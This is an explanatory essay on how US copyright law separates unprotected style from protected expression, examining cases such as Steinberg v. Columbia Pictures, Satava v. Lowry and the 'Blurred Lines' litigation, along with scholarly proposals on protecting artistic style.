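# Where law has drawn lines between imitating style and copying expression

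## What copyright protects and how copying is proved

Copyright gives the author of a novel, song, painting or film control over the copying of that work. In the United States, the right arises when the author fixes an original work in some lasting form. It covers the work's expression, meaning the particular words, notes, lines or shapes the author set down. Style, the recurring features by which people recognise the work of an artist, school or genre, is hard to fit into this scheme because it exists only in actual brushstrokes or bars of music, yet no single work contains all of it. American courts have mostly left style free for anyone to use, applying a few rules that recur in almost every lawsuit over imitation.

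### Ideas, methods and expression

Congress put the central rule, known as the idea–expression distinction, in section 102(b) of the Copyright Act. Under the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright* (1990), copyright never protects an "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", even one that appears in an original work. The list does not include "style", so a judge who wants to leave a style unprotected has to class it as an idea, a concept or a method.

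The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a Supreme Court case about bookkeeping. Around 1860 Charles Selden published books explaining a system of ruled columns and headings that let a merchant see a whole day, week or month on one page or two facing pages. Baker sold account-books that worked on a similar plan, and after Selden's death the holder of his copyrights sued. Justice Bradley, writing for the Court, sided with Baker. Selden's copyright covered his explanation of the system, but anyone could use the system and the ruled lines it required. Bradley reasoned that methods belong to patent law, where officials check that an invention is new before granting a monopoly. Copyright involves no such check, so using it to monopolize a method would be, he wrote, "a surprise and a fraud upon the public". Primary Sources on Copyright, a historical archive, places the case among the limits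 that judges devised as copyright grew from a right to reprint a text into a much broader right.

Bradley also wrote that a book on perspective gives its author no exclusive right to the "modes of drawing" it teaches, even if nobody knew them before. But he excepted "pictorial illustrations addressed to the taste", because "their form is their essence". On this reasoning, anyone may use a way of drawing but not copy a finished picture. A style is a way of drawing whose main purpose is how the finished picture looks, so either the rule or the exception could apply to it, and Bradley had no occasion to decide which does.

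### Hand's series of abstractions

Half a century later Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, explained why the line is hard to find. Copyright textbooks still routinely include his opinion, according to Marquette University Law School's *Learned Hand* (2018). The author of the stage hit *Abie's Irish Rose* had sued over a film, *The Cohens and the Kellys*. In both stories, a secret marriage joins a Jewish family and an Irish one, the fathers are furious, and they reconcile after grandchildren are born.

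In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, Hand (1930) noted that copyright cannot be limited to the literal text, or a plagiarist would escape by making trivial changes. But anyone can describe a play in less and less detail, and Hand pictured these descriptions as a series. A detailed description of *Abie's Irish Rose* has a Catholic bride passed off as Jewish, three wedding ceremonies, and twins whom each grandfather comes to see at Christmas. A looser one has two religious zealots reconciled by their grandchildren. An even looser one has two hostile families whose children marry, which is more or less *Romeo and Juliet*. At some point in the series, the description no longer captures the author's expression, only her idea, but Hand wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

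No formula can fix the line between idea and expression, because two works seem more alike the more generally they are described. The playwright's side had in effect tried one, charting the four characters common to both works and breaking each down into emotions such as love, anger and disgust, which matched. Hand found these words too general to be useful, since "love" covered both a father who doted on his son and one who showed his daughter affection a single time. A character also gets less protection the more faintly its author sketched it. If Shakespeare were still in copyright, someone who closely imitated Sir Toby Belch might infringe, but anyone could write about a riotous knight who disturbs a household. Hand conceded that any line would seem arbitrary, but he drew one and ruled for the film's producers.

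Pictures can also be described in general or specific terms. "Watercolours with loose ink outlines" describes thousands of works. A description that adds a lemon-yellow window in a blue street and a walking figure cut off by the left edge comes close to identifying a single work.

### Originality, stock elements and thin protection

Copyright protects only what the author contributed. Stanford's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co* describes the leading case. Feist was compiling a directory for 11 telephone service areas, and when Rural refused to license its white pages, Feist took the listings anyway. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Feist because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and Rural's way of choosing and ordering them lacked the necessary "modicum of creativity". A work is therefore original if it comes from its author and shows at least a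 little creativity, even if it is not novel. Hand (1936), in *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al*, had already rejected the notion that a play must be new in the way an invention must. Earlier plays with the same incidents are no obstacle to copyright if the author did not use them.

Courts also set aside stock elements, or scènes à faire, which are practically unavoidable in a subject or genre, like the saloon in a western. The Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity*, a model jury instruction with commentary for federal courts in California and other western states, gives the example of a home-computer karate game. Its maker could object only to "virtually identical" copying of features inherent in the sport. If an idea can be expressed in only one way, idea and expression merge, and the author gets no protection. This merger doctrine also comes from *Baker*.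 *The Distinction Between Idea and Expression*, a legal commentary, takes from that case the rule that copying is lawful when nobody could use the idea without copying.

Copyright protection falls on a sliding scale, depending on how many ways an idea can be expressed. WIPO's *Barbie and Bratz* (2011) explains the scale with two examples. A writer can tell a mystery story in countless ways, so protection for a mystery novel is broad and covers copies that are substantially similar. A designer has few ways to draw a computer icon for discarding files, so protection for the icon is thin and an infringing copy has to be nearly exact. Kozinski (2010) applied the scale in *Mattel v. MGA Entertainment*, a dispute between the makers of Barbie and of Bratz, a line of dolls with large heads and a sulky look. The trial judge had treated the Bratz dolls' "unique style" and "distinct look or attitude"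 as protectable. The appeals court disagreed, saying in a passage quoted by Sookman (2010) in *Copyright doesn't protect dolls with a bratty look* that a bratty look or attitude is an unprotectable idea, as is trendy clothing on a doll.

Copyright can protect an original selection and arrangement of elements that are not protected individually. *Feist* allows this even for bare facts, provided that someone has chosen or ordered them with some originality. Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* traces an influential application to a 1970 dispute over greeting cards. The phrases on the cards were too common to protect individually, but the Ninth Circuit found that the defendant's cards, taken whole, matched the originals "in total concept and feel". The court has since reasoned in a similar way about choreography, where a dancer's particular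 sequence of movements may be protected even though a single movement is not. The combination must be original, however, so a list of commonplace features does not qualify just because someone calls it an arrangement.

Style comes closest to protection by this route. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that the slogan "you can't copyright style" is probably wrong. His *Elements of Style* (2024) defines style as a combination of expressive choices, and points out that choices copyright would not protect individually may qualify together. He acknowledges decisions that went the other way. A court in 2020 rejected a claim to own the anime art style, and another refused to protect a candle company's practice of running photographs to the edge of its labels. Those claims were very general, so the decisions do little to weaken his argument, which is strong where one picture repeats the combination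 of choices in another. Sobel also holds that protectable style can span several works by the same artist. An artist with a recognisable style would need this broader version, but Sobel himself accepts that there are powerful arguments for confining copyright to one work at a time.

### From ownership to copying

Smith (2018) states in *Williams v. Gaye*, the appeal over the song "Blurred Lines", that a copyright owner who sues must prove ownership of the copyright and copying of protected elements. Proving copying has two stages. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, separated whether the defendant copied at all from whether the defendant took enough protected material for the copying to be unlawful. A defendant who copied a great deal can therefore still win if none of the copied material was protected.

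Defendants seldom admit copying, so plaintiffs usually prove it by inference. According to the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying*, another model instruction, they ordinarily show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar in their original elements. Without evidence of access, a plaintiff can rely on a "striking similarity" that coincidence or a common source could not plausibly explain. A defendant can answer by proving independent creation. In a 1971 case, a jeweller who had seen a competitor's pin and made one that plainly resembled it still won, because the trial court believed that he had designed his own. Until 2020 the Ninth Circuit also applied an "inverse ratio rule", under which strong proof of access lowered how much similarity a plaintiff had to show. The rule put artists at a disadvantage if they admitted to being fans of the plaintiff's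 work.

The plaintiff must then show that the works are substantially similar in what copyright protects, and courts on the two coasts judge this differently. The Ninth Circuit applies two tests, and a plaintiff must pass both. For the extrinsic test, the parties' experts break the works into elements, the judge filters out ideas, facts and stock material, and the court compares what remains. If too little of what remains is similar, the judge can dismiss the claim without a trial. For the intrinsic test, jurors decide without help from experts whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the two works substantially similar in total concept and feel.

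The Second Circuit mainly uses a single test, the ordinary observer test. In *Peter Pan Fabrics*, a 1960 case about dress material, Hand asked whether someone who was not looking for differences would overlook them and find the two designs' aesthetic appeal the same. When a work contains much unprotected material, later judges have asked how a "more discerning" observer, who disregards that material, would respond. Experts may help show that copying took place, but a lay person's response determines whether it was unlawful. Weintraub's *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Adopt "Ordinary Observer" Test for Substantial Similarity* (2021) reports that the Ninth Circuit declined to adopt this approach in 2021, when music publishers asked it to do so in a case claiming that "You Raise Me Up" infringed an older song.

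Either method can mislead when two works resemble each other in style. Taking a work apart can obscure the combination of elements that made it original. It can also create a false likeness. In another of the songwriter Ira Arnstein's lawsuits, quoted by GW Law, Hand described how moving notes from the accompaniment to the melody, raising them an octave and trimming the phrase could produce a match that no listener would hear. When jurors instead compare overall impressions, or "concept and feel", they may well respond to mood and manner, which section 102(b) was meant to leave unprotected. The Ninth Circuit's filtering stage only partly guards against this, since the jury then considers the work as a whole.

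Under the two-part test, a defendant can win on the extrinsic test before trial, but a plaintiff always has to persuade a jury on the intrinsic one. Some judges have questioned whether this disadvantages copyright owners, according to IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), a briefing from an intellectual property institute at the University of Akron. In September 2026 a photographer's lawyer urged an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit to abolish the intrinsic test, as Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reported. The judges had not ruled by early December.

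### Two harbour paintings

Suppose that a painter, Ada, exhibits a harbour at dawn. She works with a palette knife in thick strokes of orange and violet and outlines every object in black. Three red boats fan out from the lower left corner. A woman with a blue umbrella sits on the quay, and the broken reflection of a mast leads the eye to her feet. Ben visits the exhibition, admires the picture and paints a harbour of his own. A court comparing the two might sort what they share like this:

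| Shared feature | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A harbour at dawn, before the day's work | Idea | A subject and a mood, open to any painter |
| Palette knife, orange and violet, black outlines | Idea or method | Ada's style: a way of painting that she could apply to any scene |
| Boats, gulls, a lighthouse, reflections | Stock elements | A viewer expects them in a harbour |
| Three red boats fanned from one corner, the woman with the umbrella, the reflection that leads to her | Expression | Ada's own choices, combined in one composition |

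If Ben's picture shares only the features in the first three rows, Ada should lose. He had access and plainly borrowed, but only things she does not own. If he also repeats the boats, the woman and the reflection in the same places, she has a strong claim, and changing the umbrella to green will not defeat it.

In a harder, intermediate case, Ben might keep the fan of boats and the line leading to a seated figure, but turn the woman into a fisherman and the mast into a crane. Ada would say he took her composition. Ben would say he used a diagonal leading to a person, a technique taught in drawing manuals. Both descriptions are accurate, but Ben's is more general, so it falls at a different point in Hand's series. If Ada painted a real harbour, the position of its lighthouse is a fact, and Ben may put it in the same spot.

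### Two copyrights in recorded music

A recorded song can have two copyrights, because Congress listed musical works and sound recordings as separate categories. The composition copyright covers the melody, harmony, rhythm and words as written, while the sound recording copyright covers one recorded performance. The two often have different owners. Smith notes that the writers of "Blurred Lines" owned the composition copyright and two record companies owned the recording copyright.

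A band that performs someone else's song uses the composition but not the recording, whereas a producer who copies three seconds of the record may have used both. Under section 114(b) of the Act, the recording copyright covers only the actual recorded sounds, so a studio may hire players to imitate a record's drum tone, vocal delivery and echo as closely as they can. The studio still needs a licence for the composition if they play the same song. For older songs registered under the Copyright Act of 1909, copyright in the composition may cover only the deposit copy, the sheet music filed with the Copyright Office, which often leaves out much of what a listener would recognise.

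### Fair use

Even a defendant who took protected expression may escape liability through fair use. Section 107 of the Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the original work, for instance whether it is factual or imaginative
3. how much of the original the defendant took, and how important that part was
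4. the effect on the market for the original or on its value

Congress gave the fair use factors no fixed weights. Someone who copies only a style does not need the defence, because they have not infringed copyright.

### Why leave style free

The oldest argument for protecting expression but not ideas is that later authors would otherwise need permission from whoever expressed an idea first. Kozinski made this argument in the Bratz case, writing that "Degas can't prohibit other artists from painting ballerinas," as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hand took the same view of the author of *Abie's Irish Rose*, who could not keep her theme to herself even if she had discovered it. Artists also learn by imitation, so a right in style would burden beginners most. Another argument is based on free speech. According to Washington State University's *What copyright does not protect*, the First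 Amendment really protects the freedom to communicate facts and ideas, which copyright would restrict if it reached beyond expression.

The opposing argument concerns incentives. An artist may spend years developing a style that buyers recognise, and if others can immediately sell work in that style, the reward for developing it shrinks. In *When Style Becomes Substance*, Yi (2026) applies this argument to image generators, which can imitate an artist in response to a short prompt. She adds that the imitations can harm the artist's reputation when they show subjects the artist would refuse to draw. Her remedy is modelled on architectural copyright, which covers a building's overall form and the arrangement of its spaces but not standard features, so nobody owns the arch or art deco. On this analogy, Van Gogh could not have claimed swirling brushstrokes or vivid colour, but might have claimed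 his way of combining them.

Yi is right that cheap imitation changes the economics, although she offers no figures for how much artists lose or how many would stop working. The analogy to architecture is weaker, because an architect's copyright covers the arrangement in a particular design, and painters already have the equivalent for each canvas. A right in the combination that runs through all of Van Gogh's canvases would cover something more abstract, and a court would have to decide how much of it he took from Japanese prints and from other painters he knew in Paris.

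## Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures: a drawing style on a film poster

*Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* is one of the few American rulings to count an artist's way of drawing in his favour. It concerned the cover that Saul Steinberg, known for his cartoons in *The New Yorker*, drew for the magazine's issue of 29 March 1976. Fisher (2014), in *Steinberg Illustrations*, gives its title as *View of the World from 9th Avenue* and its materials as ink, pencil, coloured pencil and watercolour. The drawing is a joke about how a New Yorker sees the world. Four blocks of Manhattan fill the lower half, with people, cars and water towers drawn in some detail. Across the Hudson River, the rest of the United States is a brown strip labelled "Jersey" and a green trapezoid with a few rocks and the names of seven cities and two states. China, Japan and Russia are flat shapes beneath a red horizon.

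In 1984 Columbia Pictures advertised *Moscow on the Hudson*, a film about a Russian who defects in New York, with a poster that looked much like Steinberg's cover. Steinberg sued the same year. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1987), Judge Louis Stanton of the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, held that the poster infringed Steinberg's copyright. The Los Angeles Times' *Movies* (1987) reported that he left damages for a hearing that September. Both sides had asked for a ruling without a trial and neither had requested a jury, so Stanton compared the pictures himself and gave his reasons in writing. Jurors give no such reasons, and his opinion is an unusually full record of how someone decided that an imitation had gone too far.

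### Two views of Manhattan

Columbia could hardly deny that it had started from Steinberg's cover. Its art director, Kevin Nolan, had bought a poster of the cover and hung it in his office. He told Craig Nelson, the artist he hired to carry out his design, to use it to make the picture look more recognisably like New York. Nelson acknowledged using the facade of one building for that reason. Stanton therefore had to decide only whether the pictures were too similar. He asked whether an average lay observer would recognise the film poster as taken from the cover, a standard he considered milder than the one Learned Hand had applied to dress material.

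Both pictures show a view from above, straight down a wide two-way street that crosses two avenues before it reaches a river. Both show about four blocks in detail and the world beyond in less. A narrow band of blue wash represents the sky, and a red band marks the horizon. Stanton thought a viewer could mistake many details in one picture for details in the other, including the water towers, the cars, a red sign above a parking lot and many of the buildings. Nelson had moved some ornaments and facades, but he had kept even the errors in Steinberg's shadows. He also labelled the streets in Steinberg's childlike, spiky capitals.

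The poster differs noticeably from the cover. It faces east across the Atlantic and shows Moscow on the horizon in more detail than Steinberg gave any distant place. London, Paris and Rome are each represented by one landmark, with the Leaning Tower of Pisa used for Rome. The film's three main characters, copied from a photograph, cover the lower third. These differences did not help Columbia, because an infringer is still liable for what he copied even if he drew other parts himself. Nelson had, in any case, finished the map before anyone added the characters and text.

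### What Columbia was free to take

Both sides agreed that nobody owned the idea of "a map of the world from an egocentrically myopic perspective," so Columbia could have used it. Columbia could also have shown a New York street with pedestrians, lampposts and water towers, since a viewer would expect them there. Steinberg's complaint was about how he had drawn these things. He had invented the buildings, inspired by the general look of the West Side, so another artist could not have arrived at the same facades by sketching a real block.

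Columbia's lawyers also argued that a city with a grid of streets more or less has to look like that from above. Stanton answered that most cross streets in New York run one way, so a wide two-way street was a choice. When the lawyers traced the bands of colour to a traditional Japanese technique, he replied, borrowing a line from Justice Holmes, that artists may copy the original source but not someone else's copy of it. Columbia also claimed that the poster was a parody and therefore fair use. This defence failed because a parody has to make fun, at least in part, of the work it borrows from, and Columbia had used Steinberg's drawing to sell an unrelated film.

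Other artists had by then published many posters showing the world as seen from other cities, and Steinberg conceded that they had drawn those places in the same manner as his New York. Columbia argued that by tolerating these posters he had lost the right to object to its own. Stanton saw no evidence that they infringed. He wrote that they derived at most from Steinberg's idea and that none, unlike Columbia's, closely copied the picture. Nobody had sued over those posters, so his remark did not decide whether they were lawful. But it suggests that an artist could lawfully have drawn Chicago with the same joke and in something like Steinberg's manner.

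### Style as one ingredient of expression

Stanton nevertheless included style in his comparison of the posters, though he had excluded the idea of the map. He saw a "striking stylistic relationship" between them at first glance, and called it significant because "style is one ingredient of 'expression'". By style he meant the sketchy, whimsical drawing that had become one of Steinberg's hallmarks. He did not hold that Columbia would have infringed merely by hiring someone to draw whimsically.

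Stanton was less clear about whether the stylistic likeness was evidence of copying or part of what Columbia had wrongly taken. He used the lettering as evidence, reasoning that people associated spiky capitals with New York only through Steinberg's poster, so Nelson must have got them from there. He also treated Columbia's use of *The New Yorker*'s usual typeface as evidence of copying, and noted that copyright does not cover a typeface. He never made this distinction between evidence and infringement for the drawing itself.

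Stanton found the strongest similarity in the rendering of the city blocks, although Sobel reads the decision as focused on the stylistic relationship. Most of Stanton's examples are details a viewer could trace, such as the course of the street, the windows and the misplaced shadows. Steinberg would probably still have won if the poster had lacked the whimsical line. Judging by what Stanton wrote about the other cities, Steinberg would probably have lost if Columbia had kept that line but invented its own blocks.

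### Cubists, cardinals and jellyfish

Stanton cited *Dave Grossman Designs, Inc. v. Bortin* (N.D. Ill. 1972), a standard authority for the rule that copyright does not protect style. In that case, a dispute over statues of children, Judge Will explained the rule with an example. Picasso might own the copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but any other artist could still paint in the Cubist manner, and could even paint three women, without substantially copying Picasso's specific expression. Steinberg's victory is compatible with this rule because a painter who takes up Cubism still has to decide where each plane of a face goes, whereas Columbia copied most of the equivalent decisions from Steinberg.

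If the copyright in a picture covered its style, artists who sold that copyright could lose the right to keep painting in their own style. Albert Earl Gilbert, a well-known wildlife artist, painted a watercolour called "Cardinals on Apple Blossom" in 1972 and sold it, with the reproduction rights, for $1,500. A few years later he painted cardinals again for the Franklin Mint, which sold engravings of the new picture, and the owner of the first one claimed infringement. Gilbert had reused some of his photographs, slides and sketches, but he had also added new ones and had not used the two stuffed birds that served as models for the first painting. During the trial he painted a cardinal in the courtroom. The trial judge found that he had not copied his earlier picture, and the Third Circuit agreed in *Franklin Mint Corp. v. National Wildlife Art Exchange, Inc.* (1978).

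The judges added that a picture of "photograph-like clarity and accuracy" gets only weak protection, because its expression and its subject nearly coincide. A bird painter, for example, has to get the plumage right. The judges thought it easier to define the copyright of an impressionist like Monet, since anyone looking at his Rouen Cathedral can distinguish the building from Monet's interpretation of it. Sobel, following the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, objects that realism is a style too. Live cardinals are not flat, motionless and shadowless against a white background, and viewers have learned to look past those conventions. The objection seems right, but it does not undermine the result, which rested on the finding that Gilbert had not copied. The Monet passage also suggests that a distinctive style may widen the protection of a particular painting, because more of what the viewer sees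 is the painter's own contribution, without giving the painter any claim on other people's pictures.

Richard Satava, a glass artist from California, also lost, even though he did show that his rival knew his work. In 1990, inspired by an aquarium display, he began selling glass jellyfish, each enclosed in a bullet-shaped outer layer of clear glass. By 2002 he was making about 300 a month. Christopher Lowry, in Hawaii, made sculptures so similar that many people confused them with Satava's. Lowry admitted that he had seen one of Satava's in a magazine and examined another when a customer brought it to him for repair. A trial judge ordered Lowry to stop making anything that matched a one-sentence description of a colourful, upright jellyfish with tendril-like tentacles and a rounded bell, inside a tapering shroud of clear glass.

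The Ninth Circuit reversed that order in *Satava v. Lowry* (2003). Judge Ronald Gould went through the description and found nearly everything in it unprotectable. Many jellyfish have tentacles and rounded bells, many are brightly coloured, and they swim upright. Clear glass suits a sea creature, and tapered shrouds are standard in glass-in-glass sculpture, a centuries-old art form. Gould held that a combination of unprotected elements qualifies for copyright only if the elements are "numerous enough" and their selection and arrangement "original enough", and that Satava's half-dozen elements did not meet this test. Satava kept a thin copyright in features such as the curls of particular tendrils and the arrangement of certain hues.

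*Copyright Claim in Frog Croaks* (2008), a post on the copyright scholar William Patry's blog, calls the court's approach to sculptures of real animals "singularly restrictive". One weakness is that Gould relied partly on dozens of photographs of other glass jellyfish to show that Satava's choices were commonplace, without saying which of those sculptures predated Satava's. An artist whose work sells well attracts imitators, who can make his choices look standard. The Ninth Circuit later took a similar approach to pictures. It ruled against an artist whose pen-and-ink drawing of two dolphins passing each other resembled another artist's full-colour painting, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Who Doesn't Love Dolphins?*

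These cases differ from Steinberg's mainly in the source of the resemblance. Two pictures of the same species will look alike even if neither artist has seen the other's work, and so will two glass jellyfish made by the same technique. Nothing outside Steinberg's drawing would have led Nelson to those facades or those faulty shadows. The amount of detail also matters. The trial judge had given Satava rights over everything that fit a one-sentence description, while Stanton could identify several specific buildings that matched.

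### Testing the slogan

Lawyers often reduce such decisions to the slogan that nobody can copyright style. Sobel objects that the word "style" covers too many things. It can mean a genre such as pointillism, the habits that mark one artist's work, or the look of a single picture. Courts also tend to choose the label after they have reached a result, calling what they protect "expression" and what they don't protect "style", which makes the slogan always true but useless for predicting how a court will rule.

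Steinberg's case supports Sobel's argument for single pictures, since Stanton counted the manner of drawing along with everything else. Some judges have also admitted that the usual method of breaking a work into parts works poorly for pictures. In a 2005 case about a photograph, which Sobel quotes, Lewis Kaplan doubted that idea and expression are distinct in visual art, because an artist's idea is partly to show a particular subject in a particular way.

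Sobel's further claim, that protectable style can extend over several works, has less support. In *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016), an artist who arranged bright colours in simple geometric shapes sued over a Starbucks campaign with similar designs. She alleged that an advertising agency working for Starbucks had first approached her and that she had declined. The court refused to compare the campaign with her work in general and required her to show that it resembled a particular picture, because anything broader would be a claim over style. In an earlier case against General Motors, the Second Circuit accepted that style is one of many considerations in judging similarity, but found that a general likeness in style was not enough.

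Sobel points out that courts do sometimes combine works. One court treated James Bond as a character developed over sixteen films and stopped a Honda commercial about a similar spy. Another added together the copying from 84 episodes of *Seinfeld* when it judged a book of 643 trivia questions. Sobel then imagines a painter with 500 canvases in one style. If someone uses an image generator to make another portrait in that style, and it is not substantially similar to any single canvas, the painter has no claim. But if she had published all 500 in a coffee-table book and the user had asked for page 501, a jury could compare the same portrait with the whole book, since the book is one work, and find infringement. If so, Sobel argues, requiring similarity to a single work would only encourage artists to package their pictures differently.

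The example shows that the unit of comparison is somewhat arbitrary, but not that the portrait infringes. Sobel stipulates that a reasonable jury could find the portrait substantially similar to the book, which is the hard part to establish. The *Seinfeld* book took identifiable fragments from many episodes, and a portrait that took identifiable fragments from many canvases might infringe in the same way. But page 501 may share only a palette and a way of painting faces with the rest, and those are just as general when repeated across 500 pages. The Bond case comes closer to protecting something general. Sobel defends its method but thinks it reached the wrong result.

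### Copying both form and subject

In *Copyrighting Style* (2025), Christopher Buccafusco, a law professor at Duke University, finds that the federal courts that have considered whether copyright protects an artist's style are evenly split. They all ask whether style is idea or expression, but he thinks this is the wrong question because style is both. He would hold defendants liable only if they copied both the expressive form of a work and the ideas or subject matter to which the artist had applied that form.

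Columbia would still lose under this rule, since it took both Steinberg's drawing style and his subject, blocks of Manhattan in front of a shrunken world. Someone who drew a dentist's waiting room in the same sketchy line would not infringe, nor would someone who painted a New Yorker's view of the world in the style of Monet. The rule is easier to follow than Hand's series of abstractions because an artist can usually tell whether she has borrowed a style, a subject or both. Many of the pictures people now request from image generators would also be lawful, because they combine a known artist's style with a subject the artist never drew.

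The rule would not settle every case, however. Lowry's sculptures had both the form and the subject of Satava's, and a Cubist who paints three women shares both with Picasso. Buccafusco proposes only a minimum condition for liability, so a court would still have to set aside stock elements and ask how closely the defendant followed the plaintiff's particular choices. It would also have to decide how generally to describe the subject, the same problem Hand faced. The posters of other cities were lawful if Steinberg's subject was Manhattan, but they might not have been if it was any city whose residents exaggerate its importance.

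### Who would own a school of art

Judges who refuse to protect style worry mostly about monopoly. Gould wrote that Congress did not intend artists to "fence off private preserves from within the public domain", and he thought Satava's claim would have given him every lifelike glass sculpture of a single upright jellyfish. *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, similarly objects that the Bond decision might let a studio claim every film about a suave spy with gadgets and beautiful companions. A monopoly over a school of painting would be much broader. American copyright in a new work lasts for seventy years after the author's death, so if it covered style, the owner of a movement like Cubism could control it long after it had stopped being new. It would also be hard to say who owned it, since Picasso and Georges Braque developed Cubism together.

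Sobel answers that the rule against owning ideas already deals with this danger, whether an artist relies on one picture or on 500. But that depends on judges applying the rule well, and trademark law offers a discouraging example of a court protecting a painter's style. In *Romm Art v. Simcha* (1992), a federal judge in New York treated the style of a series of paintings of women in cafés as trade dress, meaning a look by which buyers recognize where a product comes from. He issued a preliminary injunction against a rival who sold art in a similar style. *Recent acquisitions* (2018), a post on Tushnet's blog, calls the decision "absolutely terrible". The judge found the style distinctive because it was artistic and imaginative, which is true of almost any style worth imitating.

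## Blurred Lines: a jury verdict about feel

In March 2015, after a seven-day trial and two days of deliberation, the jury in *Williams v. Gaye* found that "Blurred Lines", the world's best-selling single of 2013, infringed the copyright in Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", a number-one hit from 1977. The jury gave no reasons, whereas Judge Stanton had explained in writing which parts of Steinberg's drawing Columbia copied. The two songs share a groove, the rhythmic feel of a dance track. Both sides agreed that nobody can own a groove, but lawyers and musicians still dispute whether the verdict in effect gave Gaye's heirs ownership of one.

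Pharrell Williams and Robin Thicke wrote and recorded "Blurred Lines" in June 2012, and the rapper T.I. added a verse seven months later. Gaye's heirs demanded payment, and when negotiations failed, the songwriters sued first, in August 2013, asking a federal court in California to declare that they had not infringed. The heirs counterclaimed. They also alleged that Thicke's "Love After War" infringed another Gaye song, "After the Dance", but the jury rejected that claim.

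### Six pages of sheet music

Marvin Gaye made "Got to Give It Up" in his studio in 1976. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharrell Williams v. Frankie Gaye* (2018), he did not write or fluently read music, and an unidentified transcriber wrote the song down after he recorded it. A music company then filed six handwritten pages with the Copyright Office. This deposit copy has the words and vocal melody throughout, along with chord names. It includes only eight bars of the bass line, followed by an instruction to continue in a similar way, and has no keyboard part.

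Since Gaye wrote the song before 1978, the Copyright Act of 1909 applied. The trial judge, John Kronstadt, ruled that the heirs' copyright covered only what was on the six pages. That excluded much of what people recognise in the record, such as the cowbell and the party noises. The jurors therefore heard edited clips and specially made versions instead of the commercial recording. Each side had prepared its own to contain only what it thought the pages showed. The appeal judges assumed, without deciding, that Kronstadt had read the 1909 Act correctly.

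### Eight similarities, and the ones that came back

The heirs' main expert, the musicologist Judith Finell, described a "constellation" of eight similarities:

1. a "signature phrase" in the vocal melody
2. the hooks, by which she meant a pop song's most memorable melodic material
3. hooks with backing vocals
4. "Theme X", her name for a repeated four-note backing vocal
5. backup hooks
6. the bass melodies
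7. the keyboard parts
8. unusual choices of percussion

Sandy Wilbur, the songwriters' musicologist, disputed every item. In October 2014 Kronstadt applied the extrinsic test, the element-by-element comparison that comes before a trial. He filtered out the backing vocals, Theme X, the descending bass line, the keyboard rhythms and the percussion, which Wilbur said were not in the deposit copy. He made similar cuts to a list by the heirs' second expert, Ingrid Monson, a professor of music at Harvard. The experts still disagreed about the signature phrases, hooks, bass lines, chords, harmonic structures and vocal melodies, and Kronstadt thought that disagreement was enough to send the case to a jury.

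Some of the elements Kronstadt had filtered out still reached the jury. At trial Finell maintained that the deposit copy did contain Theme X, the keyboard rhythms and the descending bass line, arguing that sheet music of this kind is shorthand that a musician knows how to fill in. During four hours of cross-examination she conceded that the notes of Theme X did not appear on the pages, and that her bass melody differed from the written one. Wilbur had also interpreted the pages, leaving out the bass line where it would have clashed with the chords, although the notation called for the player to continue it. Kronstadt let the jurors decide which expert to believe, and in his instructions he listed Theme X and the keyboard parts among the matters on which they had heard evidence.

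Monson also played three mash-ups to show that the songs were compatible in melody and harmony. They set Gaye's singing to the accompaniment of "Blurred Lines" and the singing from "Blurred Lines" to Gaye's accompaniment. This is weak evidence of copying, since unrelated songs with compatible chords often fit together. The songwriters had tried to make that point with a video in which performers sing 38 popular songs over the same four chords, but Kronstadt did not let the jury see it. The mash-ups also let jurors hear Gaye's own voice, although the trial was supposed to be about sheet music.

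### Half of the song

The jurors found Thicke and Williams liable and cleared T.I. and the record companies. Kronstadt reduced two of the awards and added a share of future income.

| Award to Gaye's heirs | Jury | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $4,000,000 | $3,188,527.50 |
| Thicke's profits | $1,768,191.88 | $1,768,191.88 |
| Profits of Williams and his publishing company | $1,610,455.31 | $357,630.96 |
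| Future songwriter and publishing revenue | none | 50% |

The damages equal half of the song's publishing revenue. Kronstadt corrected them because he had told the jury that this revenue was $8 million, when the parties had agreed on $6,377,055. The one-half figure came from Nancie Stern, who values the use of older songs in new ones. She played excerpts of the two songs back and forth and concluded that the heirs could have charged 50% for a licence before "Blurred Lines" came out, and 75% to 100% afterwards. She described an industry convention that assigns half of a song's value to the music and half to the words, so 50% is the share of someone who had written all of the music.

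The songwriters argued that the heirs should get only 5% of the profits, because Wilbur had found that less than 5% of "Blurred Lines" contained allegedly similar elements. Finell had testified that nearly every bar contained a similarity. The final awards came to about 40% of non-publishing profits. The appeal judges saw no clear error in a figure between the two experts' estimates.

### An appeal without a comparison

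The appeal judges upheld the verdict against Thicke and Williams by two votes to one, mostly for procedural reasons, and the majority called its decision a "cautionary tale for future trial counsel". Before a federal case goes to the jury, either side may ask the judge for judgment as a matter of law, on the ground that no reasonable jury could find for the opponent. The songwriters' lawyers did not do this. Without such a motion, the majority held, an appeal court cannot enter judgment for the losing side on the ground that the evidence was too weak. It could only review Kronstadt's refusal to order a new trial, which it would reverse only if there was an "absolute absence of evidence" for the verdict. There was some evidence, because two experts had testified to several similarities. The majority could not reconsider Kronstadt's pre-trial ruling either, because the Supreme Court generally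 bars such appeals after a full trial.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who dissented, thought these obstacles could be overcome. Kronstadt had said he would not grant such a motion "by either side", so the lawyers had some excuse for not making one. She also argued that no facts were in dispute. Both sides accepted that the songs shared certain snippets of melody. They disagreed only about whether copyright protected those snippets and whether the snippets were enough to infringe, which are partly questions of law.

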